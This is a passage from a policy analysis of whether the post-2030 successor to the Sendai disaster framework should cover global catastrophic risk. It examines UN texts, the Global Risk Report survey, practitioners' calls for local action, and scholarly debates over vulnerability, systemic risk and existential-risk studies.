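The reasons governments gave in public concern duplication and sovereignty. During the consultations, according to Guterres's 2023 brief, delegations viewed the platform positively but asked who would belong to it, who would pay, what would activate it and how it would fit with existing mechanisms. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reports that on the day of adoption, a group including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria proposed a late amendment on non-intervention in national affairs and the primacy of talks between governments. The Assembly decided not to act on it and adopted the Pact by consensus. The amendment concerned the whole Pact, so it is weak evidence that these countries blocked the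 platform. However, the cautious wording of Action 54 closely matches the delegations' questions.

According to PassBlue's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024), negotiators contested every sentence of the Declaration for months, so the softening was not due to a few objectors alone. Governments had every chance to remove the wording that survived, which makes it more useful as a precedent. The omissions are also harder to attribute to oversight.

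### What has happened since

Secretary-General Guterres has had the most success with steps he could take on his own authority. The Futures Lab exists, and its staff wrote scenarios for the first Global Risk Report. In that report, Guterres promised to finish standard operating procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025 and to publish a second edition by December 2026. It is unclear whether the UN met the first deadline.

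There has been less progress on appointing the envoy. The UN announced in October 2024 that Guterres would appoint one, and officials drew up terms of reference and a budget. But the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page from its tracker for the Declaration, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and reforms. *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, published by the School of International Futures (SOIF) to mark the Declaration's anniversary, called for an appointment that year. No appointment seems to have followed, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the decision will probably pass to the next Secretary-General.

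SOIF's *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait* explains that advocates wanted an envoy to help governments apply the Declaration and to connect the people working on it. The envoy would not have managed catastrophic risks directly, but without one, nobody at the UN has the specific job of reminding disaster negotiators about the Declaration.

### What the Global Risk Report found

The Global Risk Report is the most substantial product of the agenda so far. To choose its subjects, the United Nations (2024) reviewed more than 40 risk reports and listed over 100 risks. Researchers at the University of Denver defined each risk, estimated its likelihood by 2050 and studied its possible effects. More than 20 technical specialists, most of them from UN bodies, then reviewed a shorter list, and senior UN officials approved the final 28.

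The survey ran online from February to May 2024. It drew 1,786 responses, of which the UN kept 1,111. The largest groups were risk experts and academics (436) and civil society organisations (387). Each government could submit only one response, and 83 did, so 110 of the 193 member states did not take part as governments. Europe and North America supplied 46% of the respondents, while central, southern, eastern and south-eastern Asia, where more than half of humanity lives, supplied 15%.

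Respondents rated each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 7, and the UN combined the two ratings into an importance score, apparently by multiplying them. Respondents also rated how well multilateral institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate a smaller set of risks. The preparedness score is the average of those three ratings.

| Risk | Importance, with rank out of 28 | Preparedness, out of 7 |
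|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 (1st) | 4.8 |
| Large-scale natural hazards | 35.0 (4th) | 4.4 |
| Biorisks | 32.3 (11th) | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 32.1 (12th) | 4.2 |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 31.7 (14th) | 3.9 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 (16th) | 4.2 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 (17th) | 4.1 |
| Space-based event | 23.4 (28th) | 3.6 |

Respondents ranked pandemics and the main technological risks in the middle of the list for importance, well behind climate change and pollution. They were more worried about how soon these risks might arrive. Asked when each risk would seriously harm a large part of humanity, 42% chose 2025 to 2031 for AI and frontier technologies, and 41% chose the same period for a new pandemic. The answers on AI are more than two years old and predate most of the systems people use today.

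The UN singled out 11 risks as "global vulnerabilities", which it defined as important risks that institutions are poorly prepared for. They include AI, cybersecurity, biorisks, pandemics and natural hazards, but not weapons of mass destruction. Yet respondents scored those weapons only 0.1 points higher than AI on both importance and preparedness. Because these gaps are so small, the list is weak evidence about whether the world should worry more about AI than about nuclear war.

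The survey is fair evidence that officials and specialists from many regions regard biological and technological dangers as global problems and want governments to tackle them jointly. Respondents most often blamed weak governance and a lack of political consensus for poor risk management, and mentioned both about twice as often as a lack of funding. Because perceptions matter in a negotiation, a delegate who wants these dangers included in the successor framework could reasonably quote these findings.

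A survey of perceptions cannot measure how likely a catastrophe is or how prepared anyone is for one. Respondents gave space-based events the lowest preparedness score, even though that category includes asteroid impacts, for which governments have a working international warning network. Respondents may have been thinking of solar storms or satellites, or may not have known about the network.

The survey also covered a broader category than catastrophe in the sense that existential-risk researchers use. The UN defined a global risk as something that would have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet, which includes rising inequality. Its examples of harm from AI were inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, so a respondent could rate AI as very dangerous without considering human extinction. The UN acknowledged in the same report that it has no official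 definition of a global risk, three years after Guterres had asked for better definitions of the worst ones.

### A mandate for the successor, or a separate home

The best argument for treating this agenda as a mandate starts from a gap in Action 54, where governments agreed on how to respond to a complex global shock but did not assign anyone the work of making one less likely or less damaging. The purpose of the Sendai Framework is to reduce risk in advance. In the 2023 brief, Guterres named progress on Sendai, along with the Paris Agreement and the 2030 Agenda, as essential for limiting the effects of such shocks. The European Leadership Network's *How to save the world* finds treaties and bodies for individual catastrophic risks but none that covers existential threats as a whole. Governments have promised to prepare for global shocks and have asked the UN not to duplicate existing work.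 They could satisfy both aims by widening an agreement they already have.

The same texts can support leaving the disaster framework as it is. In the Declaration, governments put disaster risk in a paragraph about the environment and dealt with technology and global shocks elsewhere. In the Pact, they placed nuclear weapons under disarmament and dealt with non-military AI in the Global Digital Compact, which has since led to new UN bodies on AI. Action 54 does not mention Sendai. Anyone who wants catastrophic risk handled separately can also argue that a global shock involves finance, trade, energy and security, so the Secretary-General and heads of government are better placed than a disaster agency to handle it. Catastrophic risk would then have its own report, foresight staff, emergency procedures and review meeting, and the successor to Sendai could concentrate on floods, storms and earthquakes.

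This second reading fits the structure of the texts better, but the separate arrangement for global shocks is incomplete. Governments declined to create the platform, the envoy's post is empty, and the Global Risk Report measures opinion. No country has to report on its preparations for a global shock, whereas most already report data under Sendai. The arrangement also focuses on the UN's own response, while much of the useful preparation, such as food reserves and backup communications, has to happen inside countries.

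The Pact and the Declaration do not legally oblige states to widen the successor because, like the Sendai Framework, they are not binding. They make it harder for a government to object that the term "existential risk" is alien to the UN, although it could fairly reply that it accepted the term only in an opening passage that imposes no duty. Paragraph 27 of the Declaration is a stronger basis, because in it states pledged to invest in preparing for global shocks. That pledge would support a request in the successor that countries include such shocks in their national disaster strategies, but it would be much harder to derive a numerical target from it.

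Governments will review the Declaration during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028. Talks on the Sendai successor should be under way by then, so negotiators may have to choose between the two readings before anyone has formally judged whether the separate home works.

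## The case for continuity, simpler guidance and local action

Many people who carry out disaster policy want a less ambitious text. They would keep Sendai's principles, explain them in plainer language and give more power and money to the places where disasters happen. On 6 May 2025, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and Switzerland's mission to the UN brought some of them together in Geneva to discuss disaster risk reduction up to 2030 and beyond. The group agreed on eight messages, which UNDP published in *Alternative Futures for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2025).

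The participants came from at least 15 institutions, including UNDRR, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) and the UN agencies for refugees, migration and the environment. Switzerland's is the only national government listed, and the list includes no community group from a country with frequent disasters. So this case for local action comes from experienced people in international organisations, most of whom aren't local officials.

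### Unfinished targets

Reducing disaster risk can take decades. A city that adopts a better building code this year will still have most of its old schools and flats in 2040. The participants thought even the Sendai Framework's 15 years might be too short.

They also warned that accountability shifts whenever governments adopt new goals. Suppose the number of people affected by floods in a country has doubled since 2015. If the successor framework replaces that measure, the government will no longer be judged on the increase, and its next decade will be hard to compare with the last.

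Much of the Sendai Framework's work is unfinished. UNDRR projects in *Our work* that by 2030 the world will be on track with the targets for deaths, national strategies, international cooperation and early warning. It expects only some progress on the number of people affected, and does not expect the world to be on track with the targets for economic losses or infrastructure. The projection for cooperation looks optimistic, since IRDR found limited or no progress on that target.

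The accountability argument is a reason not to replace the targets, but it doesn't rule out adding to them. Governments could keep all seven, with their baselines, and also ask each country to assess its worst cases. The practitioners' best argument against a wider successor is probably the extra work. About half the countries that report under Sendai do not yet report on all seven targets, and a ministry that struggles with the current reporting forms is unlikely to produce a useful analysis of nuclear winter.

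The Global Network of Civil Society Organisations for Disaster Reduction (GNDR), which had 1,965 members in 131 countries when it published its *GPDRR 2025 Call to Action* (2025), wants more than continuity. Its eight demands overlap heavily with the Geneva messages, but it also wants governments to make disaster risk reduction legally binding. GNDR's head of policy, Murphy (2025), reports in *Policy Analysis* that the co-chairs of the 2025 Global Platform took up many of the demands but not the one for binding rules. Government and UN delegates told GNDR that disaster policy is a friendly, open field, and that binding rules could bring in the difficulties of the climate talks. Murphy replies that countries are missing their targets, perhaps because the commitments are voluntary.

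A binding agreement might be harder to extend to global catastrophe. Governments that would accept a loose phrase about existential risk in a voluntary text would probably examine it much more closely in a treaty.

### Plain words and hopeful messages

The participants complained that new terms appear faster than anyone can explain how to use them. Their examples were "anticipatory action" (acting on a forecast before the disaster arrives), "systemic risk" and "adaptive governance" (adjusting rules as conditions change). Such terms are hard to translate into local languages, and each new one tends to come with a new process that takes staff time. "Escalation potential" and "complex global shock" would presumably draw the same complaint.

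But simpler guidance still has to convey some of the ideas behind the technical terms. The United Nations reported in 2024 that insufficient understanding of systemic risk was limiting the effect of disaster policy and investment. The Geneva group itself asked for "systemic solutions" in its second message. A good guide could tell a water engineer to find out what happens to the pumps if the power fails for two weeks, without using the word "systemic". Most of what a town would do about a global catastrophe can probably be explained as plainly.

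The third message is that people in the field should replace "gloom and doom" with solutions and success stories, because constant talk of catastrophe exhausts people and leaves them feeling powerless, especially the young. This is harder to reconcile with the case for naming catastrophic risk. The group suggested publicising projects such as replanting mangroves, which protect the coast, store carbon and support fisheries. It also proposed an "impact calculator" to estimate the losses a project prevents.

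The participants cited no research on how people respond to frightening messages, so their advice about tone is the informed opinion of practitioners. A government can store grain for a year of failed harvests and tell the public that it has a plan, without dwelling on famine. But it would be a mistake to leave severe risks out of the plans because they are depressing to read about.

### Power and money for local people

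Local people usually act first in a disaster, often with very little money. In Views from the Frontline, a survey run by GNDR and nearly 200 other non-profit organisations, 80% of community members said they had no or extremely limited access to funds for disaster risk reduction. GNDR's *Strategy 2020-25* adds that in 2019 only 16% said they were included in assessing threats, making plans and acting on them. In GNDR's *Listening to local voices on disaster risk financing*, Leticia Flores, who works for an aid organisation in Honduras, says the organisation has never had money for prevention and that projects lasting six to nine months are too short.

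At the 2025 Global Platform, GNDR's director, Marcos Concepción Raba, explained why donors rarely fund such groups directly. According to GNDR's *GPDRR25* (2025), he said that donors lack the staff to supervise many small grants, answer to taxpayers at home, and doubt that small organisations can manage large sums. They therefore pay large intermediaries, often based in rich countries. Raba cited an analysis which found that local intermediaries could be 32% more cost-efficient because they avoid international salaries and overheads. This figure covers the cost of delivering programmes and doesn't show how many more people the money would protect.

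The Geneva group wants governments to transfer authority and money directly to local bodies, and to give them tools that suit the staff they have. It also suggests raising money domestically through municipal bonds, tax credits for resilient building and dedicated levies. Foreign money will be harder to find because development aid budgets are shrinking, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025).

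Support for local action extends well beyond GNDR. IFRC's *Global Platform for Risk Reduction 2025 Call to Action* (2025) asks governments to make local action the default, and IRDR scientists wrote in September 2026 that countries should reduce disaster impacts mainly at the local and national levels. UNDRR's Kamal Kishore told GNDR that local action was urgent. The surveys behind the demand are several years old and measure access to money and decisions, so they are good evidence of neglect but weaker evidence of how many lives shifting funds would save.

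### One framework or two

The Geneva group did not decide whether disaster risk reduction should keep its own global agreement after 2030 or become part of the agenda that follows the Sustainable Development Goals. It thought the answer depended on each country's institutions.

The argument for merging these agreements is that small governments have too many to serve. A ministry may have to plan and report separately on disasters, climate change, biodiversity, desertification and development, although restoring one wetland could help with all five. A single framework would save effort and encourage projects that deal with several risks at once. In *Linking disaster risk reduction, climate change, and the Sustainable Development Goals* (2017), the disaster scholar Ilan Kelman makes the related argument that the three fields are too separate and that there is no reason to keep climate change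 apart from the other two.

The participants pointed out that development also creates risk, for instance when a city counts new homes on unsafe land as progress. A merged agenda would therefore have to change how governments plan and invest, or it would mention disaster risk without anyone acting on it.

The group also saw good reasons for a separate agreement. In a country with weak institutions, a dedicated policy helps keep disasters on ministers' agendas and fill gaps in how the government manages risk. It can also give engineers and planners more detailed guidance than a broad development agenda.

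For catastrophic risk, the advantage of a merged agenda is that it would reach the people who decide what to build and fund. Finance and planning ministries have far more influence over biotechnology or food imports than a disaster agency does. But the current development agenda already has 17 goals and 169 targets. Disasters would compete with poverty, schools and health for space, and a rare global catastrophe would probably get low priority. The result would also depend on the development talks, which formally begin in autumn 2027 (Koehler, 2026, *Towards a Human rights-Centred, Transformative Agenda Beyond 2030*). These talks may be difficult, and Mbengue (2026), in *Beyond 2030*, calls for a "new political realism" about the next agenda.

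A separate framework would be easier to adapt because negotiators could add a short passage on worst cases without renegotiating the rest. But the passage would go mainly to disaster agencies, which don't control laboratories or weapons.

The Geneva group is neutral on whether to keep a separate agreement, but its other messages lean towards keeping one. It wants to continue Sendai's goals and targets, which would be difficult if they were absorbed into a new set of development goals. It also proposes a global risk management strategy to accompany the development goals, which sounds like a separate but closely linked text. Governments have begun to make such links. UNDRR reports that the adaptation indicators they adopted at the COP30 climate conference in 2025 drew extensively on Sendai's targets. A country could then collect a figure once and use it under both agreements.

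Under either option, the participants thought it "absurd" to make one agency responsible for all risk. They wanted every sector to manage its own risks, with coordination close to central economic planning. Stauffer and colleagues, arguing from the other side, similarly advised that central government should deal with global catastrophic risks.

### Room in UNDRR's strategy

UNDRR's *Strategic Framework 2026-2030* sets the agency's priorities for Sendai's last five years. It will influence the experience that UNDRR's staff and partner governments bring to talks on the successor, though it is not a proposal for that agreement. Catastrophic risk could fit within each of its four areas, but more easily in some than in others.

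| Area | Examples of UNDRR's work | Possible place for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk knowledge | The Hazard Information Profiles, global assessment reports and a guide to national risk assessment | Worst-case scenarios in the guide and the reports |
| Locally led risk reduction | A network of over 2,000 cities, and a resilience scorecard with supplements on public health and extreme heat | A supplement on long interruptions to food, power or communications |
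| Finance | Help with tracking disaster spending in budgets and with assessing investments | Public money for reserves, since private investors gain little from preventing a global catastrophe |
| Recovery readiness | Agreements on roles and funding before a disaster | Plans for recovering when other countries cannot send help |

UNDRR also commits to addressing the "full spectrum of hazards", which is broad enough to include all of this. However, its online summary of the strategy doesn't mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and it describes AI as a tool for producing risk information. The strategy permits work on catastrophes, but staff who wanted to do it would have to make the case for it against many demands that are more immediate.

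### Emerging risks

In the eighth Geneva message, the practitioners ask disaster planners to pay more attention to emerging risks. Beyond familiar floods and storms, they list new infectious diseases, other biological risks, new chemical hazards, ecosystem collapse and extreme heat. They also mention tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change becomes hard to stop or reverse. They want Sendai to cover all of these.

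The message overlaps with global catastrophic risk more than its cautious wording suggests. A collapse of the Atlantic currents, one of the threats to food that ALLFED studies, would be a tipping point. A new infectious disease could cause a pandemic like COVID-19 or one much worse. But the message does not mention AI, nuclear war or large volcanic eruptions, and its discussion of conflict is about people who face floods and droughts in places already at war.

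UNDP expected the messages to inform the summary of the Global Platform a month later. In UNDRR's *The Geneva Call for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2025), the co-chairs asked for more cooperation on emerging and cross-border risks. Their examples were glacial lake floods, rising seas, sand and dust storms, and extreme heat. They recommended using AI to speed up progress. A general request for attention to emerging risks can evidently produce a list of climate hazards, which is a practical reason to name other risks explicitly.

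### Hazards that begin elsewhere

Advocates of inclusion can reply that local capacity doesn't stop a hazard that begins elsewhere. A well-run district in Malawi can move families off the flood plain and rehearse an evacuation, but it can't prevent a pathogen from escaping a laboratory on another continent. If a nuclear war ruins harvests worldwide, the neighbours and donors who normally send food will be short of it too. Ahmed Amdihun of IGAD, a bloc of East African states, made a more modest version of this point in a session on early warning at the 2025 Global Platform. According to GNDR, he said that disasters don't stop at borders, yet cross-border governance almost never gets much attention.

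Practitioners answer that a framework protects nobody if local officials cannot use it. GNDR's *Early warnings for all will fail without local power* argues against calling community groups the "last mile" of a warning system, because they are the first to use information about a risk to protect people. A global forecast of failed harvests would be of little use to a district with no grain store, no list of vulnerable households and no authority to ration supplies.

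Both points are correct, but they concern different parts of the risk. Local officials can reduce vulnerability to almost any catastrophe that leaves survivors, but national governments usually have to act together to prevent the hazard itself. The reply from advocates of inclusion is also weaker than they need, because a voluntary disaster agreement would contribute mostly to preparation, which the practitioners know most about.

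The successor could therefore address its requests about worst cases to national governments and the UN, and keep local guidance short and practical. A district official would need instructions for handling a month without grid power, whatever the cause, but wouldn't need a definition of existential risk. Negotiators and national ministries would still have some extra work, so the practitioners' concern about workload would partly remain.

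Including global catastrophic risk would also require more scientific advice than disaster risk reduction now uses. Gill (2026), in *Rejuvenating and strengthening the science–policy interface required to implement the Sendai Framework*, found weaknesses in how the 2025 Global Platform involved scientists. For floods, local experience can make up for some of that weakness, since older residents may remember how far the river rose in the past. For a catastrophe without precedent, such as a nuclear winter, planners would have to rely on models, and local officials would need someone to translate the results into instructions they could follow.

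## Disaster scholars on vulnerability, risk creation and systemic risk

Disaster researchers often complain that governments concentrate on hazards and neglect the decisions that put people in danger, but they draw different conclusions from this about global catastrophe. Those who focus on vulnerability tend to distrust a list of catastrophic hazards because it directs attention to the volcano or the virus and away from the people it would hurt. Those who focus on systemic risk want to include global catastrophe in the new framework, but they want governments to work on the connections that spread failures and the incentives that keep producing new hazards.

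### Disasters as the result of choices

In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake hit Haiti, and in February a magnitude 8.8 earthquake hit Chile. The Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy but killed roughly 500 people, while Haiti's government put its death toll above 200,000. The Haitian earthquake was shallow and close to the capital, which explains part of the difference, but Chile also enforced strict building codes and Haiti did not.

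Since the 1970s, vulnerability scholars have used such comparisons to argue that no disaster is purely natural. They trace a death in a collapsed flat back to a missing inspection, then to a city that grew without planning, and then to the poverty or land policy that drove people there. They call the decisions that led to the death "risk creation".

IRDR's *Advancing Science for Disaster Risk Reduction Towards 2030 and Beyond* (2026) takes much the same view. It calls vulnerability and exposure the main drivers of disaster losses and stresses the inequalities behind them. It cites an article titled *Natural hazards and climate change are not drivers of disasters*.

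If negotiators adopted a list of volcanoes, pathogens and AI systems, ministries would probably start a monitoring programme for each one. But a family that already spends most of its income on food would gain little from better satellite images of a volcano. Governments can also use a list as an excuse. For example, a minister who sold off the grain reserve could blame a famine on an eruption.

This argument is persuasive for shocks to the food supply, where reserves and incomes would largely determine who survived. It is less persuasive for a pathogen designed to spread and kill, because even rich and well-run countries might have little protection. The school's evidence also comes mostly from disasters that struck one region while other regions could send help.

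The idea of risk creation fits technology better than earthquakes, because people choose to fund an experiment that makes bird flu spread more easily, while no one chooses when a fault slips. Sendai's goal already includes preventing new risk, so a scholar of vulnerability could reject a list of hazards and still want the successor to cover laboratories and weapons. IRDR's statement, however, deals only with natural hazards and treats AI as a tool for simulating disasters and estimating losses.

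In *The Peace Imperative for the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, Peters (2025) applies similar reasoning to war and wants global disaster policy to start from conflict and the root causes of risk. Peters finds Sendai's references to peace superficial and thinks the framework avoids the social and political dynamics behind disasters. The proposal addresses peacebuilding in divided societies and does not cover nuclear strategy, but it would bring disaster policy closer to the causes of a nuclear war than a hazard list would.

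Some disaster scholars doubt that hazard and vulnerability can be separated so neatly. Van Riet (2021) argues that nature and society are now too entangled for this, and that the vulnerability approach contains the hazard approach it was meant to replace. The article also builds on an older criticism that the vulnerability approach demands too much of practitioners. A flood engineer, for example, can raise a wall but can't abolish rural poverty. Despite its faults, a list of hazards gives officials something they can start on.

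### The charge against existential-risk studies

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised existential-risk studies from within the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two of the field's main institutions. They first circulated the paper on 28 December 2021, and a version appeared as a book chapter in 2024.

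Their target is what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the most influential in the field. It combines three beliefs:

- Technology should take humans beyond their present biological limits (transhumanism).
- The best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total (total utilitarianism).
- Effects on the distant future should often decide what people do now (strong longtermism).

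On this view, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, and so would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree.

Cremer and Kemp's complaint about method bears more directly on the successor to Sendai. Researchers in this tradition typically choose a few hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also consider exposure, vulnerability, the effects of the response, and how one failure leads to another. For example, Toby Ord concentrated on supervolcanoes, but Cremer and Kemp argue that a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it cut off infrastructure that much of the world relied on. They would ask how much an event would add to the chance of extinction, given how vulnerable the world is at the time, rather than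 whether it is an existential risk.

They suspect that the focus on hazards comes partly from a belief that nobody can stop a technology from being developed. If a dangerous invention will arrive anyway, there is little point in asking who is building it and why. They cite as a counterexample the 1976 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification, which seems to have curtailed military research on changing the weather.

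Cremer and Kemp also object to the field's reliance on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose, as in one of Nick Bostrom's calculations, that 10⁵⁴ people might live in the future. A one in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them would then be worth 10¹⁴ lives, or about 12,000 times the present population. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 10⁴⁰ from one in 10⁵⁰, yet the second would reduce the result to 10,000 lives. Philosophers call a related puzzle Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for someone's wallet, and the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, even though the promise is almost certainly false.

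### When the response does the damage

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that the field carries a high "response risk", meaning it could recommend actions that do more harm than good. In one version, which they call the "Stomp Reflex", a government uses a threat to justify emergency powers and then keeps them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and its provisions came to support a large surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons.

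Disaster research supports part of this warning. Cremer and Kemp report that mass panic in disasters is largely a myth, though elites do panic. They also cite a study that found more deaths in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's severity and size. This is only a correlation, and a government that is losing control may both declare more emergency powers and lose more lives.

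Cremer and Kemp worry most about proposals from within the field. Bostrom has discussed a system in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, so that officials could stop anyone about to use a world-destroying technology. Cremer and Kemp think an aspiring autocrat could easily exploit such ideas. They want researchers to separate the study of risk from the ethics of extinction, state their assumptions, adopt better methods from disaster and climate science, and submit policy proposals to citizens' assemblies.

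### How well the criticism holds up

Cremer introduced the paper in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Donors in the effective altruism movement fund much of the field. Some commenters said the paper tried to cover too much and asserted several points without arguing for them. One said it ignored the case for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The same commenter asked how a democratic process would include people not yet born. Neither Cremer and Kemp's assemblies nor leaving the decision to experts solves that problem.

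Cremer also wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop publication because they feared offending funders. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that he was keen to fund such criticism, and staff at Open Philanthropy, a large donor, said they would not hold it against anyone. But scholars can censor themselves without any threat from a donor, so these replies don't show that the fear was imaginary.

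Research on global catastrophic risk has changed. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. They describe early work that assessed each large hazard separately, and later work that considers vulnerability, exposure and links between risks. Kemp, a critic of the older approach, co-wrote this review. Sundaram and Mani describe a similar shift from philosophy towards the study of complex, connected systems. The older approach survives in the UN's work, where the 2023 survey by Stauffer and colleagues used concepts from disaster research but still produced a ranked list of hazards.

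The objection to expected value is weaker as an argument against including global catastrophe in the successor framework. The worst cases outweigh ordinary disasters even when the count includes only people alive at the time, so the case for inclusion doesn't depend on counting 10⁵⁴ future lives. But Cremer and Kemp are right that the probabilities are partly guesses, so governments shouldn't use them to rank hazards precisely.

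Their warning about emergency powers is also easier to address in a disaster framework than in a security one. A voluntary agreement gives governments no new powers, although a government might cite it to justify them. Negotiators could reduce this danger by asking that emergency measures be proportionate, expire on a fixed date and need parliamentary approval to continue.

### How a shock becomes a global catastrophe

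Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, give the fullest account of what a systemic approach would involve. Most of the 12 authors, including Kemp, Sundaram and Mani, work at the Cambridge centre, and one is at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They argue that, apart from a few hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, most of the danger comes from the global system of trade, politics, culture and infrastructure that most people depend on.

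Their framework has four parts. Hazard and vulnerability mean roughly what they do in disaster research, except that vulnerability also includes whatever turns a local problem into a global one, such as air travel in an epidemic. Amplification is the process by which damage grows far beyond the direct impact. Latent risk is danger that present conditions create but that becomes active only in a future state, especially after a collapse.

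Nuclear war is one of their examples. Combining the four parts gives a cascade like this:

1. Nine states keep nuclear weapons because their governments believe this makes them safer. A crisis between two of them turns into a war, which kills people mainly in the countries that fight it.
2. Smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet, so harvests also fail in countries that took no part.
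3. The world depends on a few staple grains, a few large exporters, and fertiliser and machinery from long supply chains. Few countries can quickly switch to other food.
4. Exporters restrict sales to protect their own people. Prices rise further, and importers who could have bought food no longer can.
5. If industrial societies collapse, the survivors may lack the knowledge to farm without modern technology. Most of the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone, which could make it harder to industrialise again.

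The war is the hazard, the cooling and the export bans amplify it, the narrow food supply is a vulnerability, and the obstacles to recovery are a latent risk.

Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world is becoming more vulnerable because it is more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. The number of air passengers, for example, rose from 2 billion to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019. They compare connection to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall, which makes each ladder less likely to fall but means that if one falls, they all do.

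The ladders also show how acting on this theory could do harm. Trade lets a country with a failed harvest buy food from one with a good harvest, so a government that cut its trade ties to prepare for a global famine could make ordinary droughts deadlier. Famines have killed far fewer people in recent decades than in the early twentieth century, partly thanks to trade and modern farming. The better response is to keep the connections and add reserves, alternative suppliers and backup systems.

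The framework organises ideas, and the paper contains no new data or estimate of how much each part adds to the risk. COVID-19 is decent evidence that travel networks and economic disruption can amplify a hazard. The 2021 Suez Canal blockage, which held up billions of dollars of trade, is much weaker evidence about catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. Arnscheidt and colleagues also admit that talk of "the system" can hide who is responsible. They point out that 78 companies and state producers account for over 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and that a handful of companies lead in AI.

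### What it would change in the next agreement

Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend changes in how governments manage risk, though they do not discuss Sendai. Each part of their framework suggests a different kind of commitment for Sendai's successor.

| Part of the framework | What governments could agree to do |
|---|---|
| Hazards | Check whether new technology, weapons or research could contribute to a global catastrophe before they fund or license it |
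| Amplification | Agree in advance to keep food and medicine moving across borders in a global shock |
| Vulnerability | Keep backups for critical infrastructure, and avoid relying on one crop, supplier or route |
| Latent risk | Preserve simple techniques and essential knowledge that survivors could use if modern systems failed for years |

Governments could also set up central offices to monitor these risks and plan responses, as Arnscheidt and colleagues propose. Because nobody can fully map a system this complex, the successor framework would need regular reviews that could change its text. The 2023 midterm review of Sendai did not change the framework's targets.

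Other researchers want smaller changes in the same direction. *Reflections and Future Directions for Multi-Hazard Risk*, a synthesis of a scientific conference, reports a strong call to stop treating hazards separately and to study how vulnerability changes. *Planetary health and disaster risk reduction* argues for closer links between disaster, climate and biodiversity governance, and for post-2030 policy that covers both fast variables, such as storms, and slow ones, such as the loss of mangroves that weaken storms.

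Negotiators can build on Sendai's preamble, which already names poverty, unplanned urbanisation, complex supply chains and pandemics among the drivers of disaster risk. But governments accepted that list in 2015, and disasters have affected far more people since then than in the decade before. Naming drivers, like naming hazards, can achieve little if no ministry has to act on them.

### Getting science into the talks

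Whichever approach negotiators prefer, they will need advice from people who understand nuclear winter, pandemics or supply chains. Gill, a geoscientist at Cardiff University, doubts that the current channels could provide it. About 10% of the more than 3,600 people who attended the 2025 Global Platform said they belonged to the science and technology community. Yet UNDRR's global scientific advisory group had no visible presence there, and the coordinators of the official group for scientists issued no statement. When Gill was writing, the advisory group's web page still listed its members from 2017–2018.

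Gill proposes three remedies:

- Scientists should have a more open way to be represented, with clear information on how to join and contact people in the international scientific unions who pass messages in both directions.
- Conferences and journals should collect findings and case studies into reports that officials can use, for instance on early warning or on one region.
- UNDRR's partners should hold a regular meeting on science and technology before the Global Platform and send it a formal document.

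These proposals are sensible and mostly cheap. The diagnosis relies on one meeting and public web pages, and Gill accepts that other UN conferences around the same time may have stretched the scientists' coordinators. The co-chairs adopted some of the main messages from civil society groups, which coordinated well, so better organisation evidently can make a difference. Gill writes mainly about natural hazards. For global catastrophic risk, the same channels would also have to reach biologists, arms-control specialists and AI researchers, who may not know of the Global Platform.

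IRDR set out nine priority areas in a February 2026 draft, partly to inform the design of the next agreement. The areas are technology and data, inequality, regional science, governance, finance, local resilience, international cooperation, monitoring, and links with climate and development. The draft recommends science advisers for governments, tools that turn research models into guidance for local planners, and a proper evaluation of Sendai and its successor. It also supports research on unequal power and "strategic ignorance", topics close to the concerns of the vulnerability school.

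The draft comes closest to discussing global catastrophe when it lists "emerging risks, and extreme hazards" among its research topics. This is striking because UNDRR and the International Science Council, which sponsor the programme, also helped publish the 2023 survey of hazards that could escalate. The draft doesn't mention that survey. This suggests that the survey has had little influence on disaster scientists' plans, though it isn't evidence that they reject global catastrophe as a subject.

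The draft's regional priorities may offer a better opening. For Africa, it lists conflict, large population movements and limited resources. For South America and the Caribbean, it emphasises inclusion and Indigenous Peoples, and for Asia and Oceania, uneven funding and capacity. All three lists include cross-border risks. Sundaram and Mani found no institution in Africa or Asia that explicitly focuses on global catastrophic or existential risk, so a proposal about failed harvests and closed borders would probably attract more partners there than one about human extinction.

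## Which hazards the successor would cover

On a plain reading, the Sendai Framework's scope paragraph already covers most of the catastrophes that existential-risk researchers study. Yet few governments plan for them, probably because a ministry writing a risk assessment needs a list of hazards more than a statement of scope.

### What the scope paragraph reaches

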